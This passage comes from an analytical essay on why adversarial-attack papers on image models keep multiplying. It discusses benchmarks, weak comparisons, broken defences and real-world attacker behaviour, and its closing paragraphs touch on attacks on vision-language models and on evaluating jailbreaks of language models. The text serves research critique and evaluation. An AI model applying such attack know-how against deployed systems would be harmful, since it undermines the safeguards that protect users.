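New defences also give attackers new targets, but they seem to explain fewer of the current image attacks. None of the 20 August titles mentions a defence as the target, though papers that attack defences still appear. In March 2026, Waseda University listed *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack*, which breaks defences that add "dummy" classes to a network. In July, it listed *Adversarial Decoys*, which attacks defences that use the attention of vision transformers. The August list also has at least three papers on defending vision-language-action models, which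 may well prompt further attacks.

Some researchers now use the same algorithms to help people protect their own pictures. *SRAP*, also from August, adds faint perturbations to photographs of faces to stop other people from using them in face-swapping software. A survey from the same month, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, covers this kind of protection for images in general. Each new image generator or editing program gives these researchers another model to attack.

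### Cheap experiments and interchangeable parts

Testing an image attack takes far less computation than training a model. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images, the number used in the transfer benchmark, needs 10,000 gradients. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet typically takes 90 passes through 1.28 million images, or about 115 million gradients, more than 11,000 times as many. Trained models and the code for older attacks are free to download, so a student with one graphics card can develop and test a new attack.

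Experiments that need little compute explain why so many people can take part, and perhaps why the literature could grow as fast as machine learning itself. They don't explain a change in the growth rate, because experiments already needed little compute in 2014, when the fast gradient sign method used a single gradient per image. They also don't explain the choice of subject, because researchers have moved towards robots and large multimodal models, which take more resources to test than small classifiers.

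Attacks are modular, so changing a single part can produce a method that nobody has published. For example, between April and July 2026, five papers with two authors in common described attacks on vision-language models that work with infrared images. The April paper used a universal patch and the May paper a general geometric method. The three July papers used warm air, a patch that resembles a QR code, and a heat pattern that also resembles one. Each may have found something the others did not, but they changed the form of the disturbance while attacking much the same target.

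The number of possible combinations is a poor guide to how many are useful. Mao and colleagues ran an automated search over millions of possible combinations, but the best attack it found was only slightly stronger than AutoAttack on standard CIFAR-10 defences.

### No proof that an attack is the best

For a neural network, unlike a linear classifier, researchers usually can't prove that an attack has found the best perturbation, so a later attack may improve on it. A proof can sometimes limit the possible improvement. For example, if an attack changes an image's label with a perturbation of 0.12, and a verification program proves that no perturbation below 0.11 can do so, a new attack could improve the result on that image by at most 0.01. But such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and the gap between the proven bound and the attack's result is often wide.

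On common test models, though, the remaining gains appear small for most norms. AttackBench showed a clear recent advance only under ℓ0. The lack of a proof leaves the question open across the whole field, so it can't by itself explain why some areas keep producing improvements and others hardly do.

### Comparisons that let weak attacks through

Many new attacks are no better than old ones. The transfer benchmark contains several that score below an older method. Some of these use less computation, but others would not have been presented as advances if they had been compared carefully with earlier methods.

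Researchers can reach such claims honestly by trying many variants and reporting the best. Suppose 20 variants of an attack all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 images. If the results vary independently, each measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically be about three points above the true rate. The measured rates differ less when all the variants are tested on the same images, because they all face the same difficult ones. But the researcher also chooses the settings, the surrogate and the rival methods, and usually spends more time tuning the new attack than the old ones.

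Weak comparisons explain how methods that bring no improvement get published, but not why people write the papers. Incentives probably matter too. A successful attack is easy to demonstrate, whereas a defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. A May 2026 paper by Youqian Zhang makes this complaint in its title, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*.

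If weak comparisons were the main cause of the growth, the number of new attacks should fall as shared benchmarks spread. There is no sign of this yet, but it is too early to judge because the transfer benchmark dates only from 2026.

### What another attack is worth

The best argument for publishing many attacks is the record of defences that failed. Between them, Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues showed that 20 published defences were less robust than their designers had claimed. Without these attacks, people might have relied on the defences, and researchers would have built on them. Tae and Lee's patch likewise overturned an earlier finding that π0 was fairly robust.

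Supporters can also argue that nobody knows in advance which attack will be needed. Square Attack, designed for attackers who cannot access a model's gradients, later proved stronger than AutoAttack's gradient attacks on some defended models. A committee that funded only obvious improvements on PGD might have rejected it. No single strategy works against every defence, which is another reason to have many methods.

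But only a few attacks seem to have entered common use. Lorenz (2024), who also tracks papers on adversarial examples, lists 19 common attack methods by year, 15 from 2014 to 2019 and only four from 2020 or later. Yet about nine-tenths of the papers on Carlini's list appeared after August 2019. Lorenz's list is one person's selection on an unfinished page, and new methods need time to become common. Still, the number of influential attacks has clearly not grown in proportion to the number of papers.

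Many new attacks also add little to our knowledge of the models they fool. In 2016, a simple iterative method could already defeat almost any undefended classifier whose gradients were available. Another white-box attack on such a classifier can be faster or change the image less visibly, but it can't reveal an unknown vulnerability. There is almost as little left to discover about the best-studied defended models.

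Both sides are right about different papers. An attack is valuable when it changes someone's judgement of a system, for example by breaking a trusted defence or a model that had passed its tests. It can also be valuable if it makes such tests faster or more reliable. A two-point gain in average transfer success usually does neither, and an attack's novelty does not show whether it is valuable. The record of broken defences therefore justifies research on attacks, but not the current number of papers.

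### Do real attackers use these methods?

Even a clear improvement may not matter outside the laboratory. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem. They point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Limits on pixel changes don't cover that attack, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since storms and accidents also remove them.

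Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A faint perturbation makes sense if a person will inspect the image and must not notice the change. In many cases nobody inspects it, or the attacker can submit any picture. A spammer, for instance, doesn't need to keep an advertisement within 8/255 of some original image, because there is no original. The advertisement only has to get through the filter and remain readable.

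*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents case studies from industry in which attackers relied on simple tactics. Phishing websites, for example, got past an image-based detector with tactics such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. Security staff therefore gave defences against gradient attacks low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include the attacker's costs in their assumptions, because an attacker has no reason to spend more on an elaborate method when a simple one works.

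The lack of known gradient attacks is only limited evidence that they are unimportant. A faint perturbation is hard to notice, so a victim may see only an ordinary mistake by the model. Attackers might also turn to stronger methods once defenders have stopped the simple ones. Gradient attacks could therefore become important, but someone who has to protect a system today gains more from blocking the tricks that attackers already use.

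The criticism applies least to perturbations that protect photographs. People who want to keep their pictures out of a face-swapping program have a reason to compute gradients, and they need the change to be faint because they still want to share the pictures. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, which Waseda University lists for April 2026, raises the problem that websites resize and compress uploaded pictures, which may remove the protection.

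In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that a decade of work has brought slow progress even on the simple problem of small changes to images, where the attacker's limits are precise and a program can count the errors. They worry about the shift to language models, where attacks have less clearly defined goals and are harder to defend against and to measure. They warn that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress.

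Recent papers on the list suggest that researchers already face the measurement problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports that language models used as judges do not reliably measure robustness. *Fair ASR* (August 2026) compares jailbreaks again, allowing each the same number of calls to the target model. AttackBench did much the same for image attacks two years earlier, allowing each the same number of passes.
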